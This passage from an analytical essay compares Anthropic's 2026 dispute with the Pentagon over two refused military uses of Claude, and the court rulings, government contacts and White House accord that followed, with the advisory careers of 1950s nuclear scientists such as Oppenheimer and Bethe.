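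The most likely explanation is that the Pentagon acted partly on policy and partly to punish Anthropic. The January policy on lawful uses changed what the Pentagon would accept, so Anthropic would probably have lost its contract even if it had refused in private. But an ordinary customer that disliked a supplier's terms would only have ended the contract. The Pentagon also tried to cut Anthropic off from unrelated business with thousands of other companies, which looks much more like punishment, and Hegseth dwelt on Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology in his announcement.

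Thirty-eight employees of AI companies told Lin's court that the measures could discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers. The council of the American Physical Society had raised a similar concern about scientific advice after the Oppenheimer hearing. In both cases, any such effect is hard to measure.

Lin's ruling made her suspension permanent, and she refused the government even a short delay, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Michael still said in early September that Anthropic remained a supply chain risk, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. After the appeals ruling, the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling did not ban Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to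 rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Refusing a use and advising restraint

The dispute only partly tests the seat-at-the-table argument, because Anthropic lost its contract for refusing to supply something, not for advising the government against building or doing it. A company can refuse to help while leaving the government free to go elsewhere. In 1949, for example, Hans Bethe refused to work on the hydrogen bomb, whereas the GAC advised that nobody should build it.

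In its negotiations with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to drop two limits on its own product and offered to help find a replacement. Separately, in a January 2026 essay, Amodei argued more broadly that democracies should draw firm lines against AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the appeals court was right about motive, the government tolerated the essay and punished the refusal. This is nearly the reverse of what happened in the 1950s, when Bethe's refusal did not keep him off Eisenhower's advisory panels, while Oppenheimer's advice made him powerful enemies.

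The reversal happened because Los Alamos could replace one theorist, while a company's refusal covered a whole product that the military was already using. Officials could also describe a refusal as an attempt to give orders, which is harder to do with advice they can ignore.

Refusing two military uses of Claude also risked less for Anthropic than slowing the development of new models would. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, and the refusal may have appealed to customers and staff. Michael accused Anthropic of exploiting the negotiations for publicity. Amodei's lawyers would dispute this, but the company's valuation rose after the exclusion. Slowing development would threaten the business that supports everything else the company does. A company's willingness to refuse a military use is therefore limited evidence that it would slow down when its own safety research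 showed a need to.

### Access after the exclusion

Parts of the government remained interested in Anthropic. On 7 April, less than six weeks after the directives, it announced that it would give selected partners its new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. It had already briefed senior officials in several agencies. On 17 April Amodei discussed possible cooperation with senior White House officials, and Anthropic called the talks "productive and constructive". News reports at the time said that NASA had begun using Mythos, and that the National Security Agency had too, even though it is part of the Pentagon.

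Lin took this interest as a sign that officials did not fear sabotage. The interest also supports the claim that frontier models give their developers access to government. A campaign group that had quarrelled with the president in February would probably not have been discussing cooperation at the White House in April. But officials wanted Mythos for its capabilities, and they did not withdraw their demand for all lawful uses, so Anthropic's renewed access had no visible effect on the dispute that had caused the break. Teller's and Brown's expertise likewise got them a hearing but did not ensure that a president would take their advice.

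Amodei asked for restraint more directly on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of development, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whether or not anyone else did.

Dario Amodei's competitors received his essay better than President Trump did. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) reported that Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed on the need to pace development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk, the owner of rival developer xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown. According to Axios, Trump rejected guardrails within days, saying that the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president.

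On 29 September, four days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, the company signed a White House accord with Trump, as did Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. In March Trump had boasted to *Politico* of firing Anthropic "like dogs". The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding. He promised that day never to "stifle" AI.

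The accord therefore gave Anthropic access and a little of what Amodei had asked for, since an outside auditor is close to an outside evaluator. It came only 17 days after his essay, but the timing alone does not show that he caused it. The accord did nothing to slow development, which was the most demanding part of his proposal and the part the president opposed. Wiesner likewise helped cancel weapons that worked badly but could not persuade Kennedy's government to build a much smaller missile force.

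A supporter of the seat-at-the-table argument could fairly object that weeks are too short a time to judge. Eisenhower announced a testing halt ten months after he first heard Rabi's case for one, and only after events had brought the secretary of state's aims into line with it. The pacing proposal could succeed in the same way if an accident or a rival's offer gave the president his own reason to slow down. Officials would then need to know which limits they could check, so the companies' technical knowledge would matter a great deal.

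### Ownership, customers and courts

Three differences from the 1950s affect how the older careers apply to AI companies. The most important is ownership. The AEC owned the nuclear material and the laboratories, so a scientist who left took only his knowledge with him. Anthropic owns Claude and can withhold new models from a government that breaks its terms. This gives it bargaining power that Oppenheimer never had, but it also gives officials a reason to treat disagreement as a threat to their supplies. Officials can respond, as Hegseth did when he raised the Defense Production Act. A model that the government has already installed will also keep working even if its maker objects.

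Anthropic also has other customers, whereas Livermore depended on the government for almost all of its budget. Anthropic's reported valuation was more than $900 billion after the Pentagon had excluded it, according to the National Law Review article, and a company that size with other customers can afford to lose a government contract. Hegseth's wider order was more dangerous because it affected those other customers. More than a hundred business clients contacted Anthropic with worries, and the company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if all the restrictions took effect. That loss would be at least twenty times the yearly value of the Pentagon agreement.

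An AI developer earns money by selling better models to private customers, so it has an incentive to believe that the world needs it to build them, even when no official asks it to. The laboratory directors had a similar incentive to believe that nuclear tests were necessary.

The third difference is that Anthropic could go to court. Strauss chose the board that heard Oppenheimer's case and then voted on the result himself. Anthropic took its case to independent judges, got its first order in 17 days and forced officials to produce their reasons. Courts can stop a government from ruining a company that criticises it, but they cannot make officials take that company's advice. In the order of 26 March, Lin (2026) left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier.
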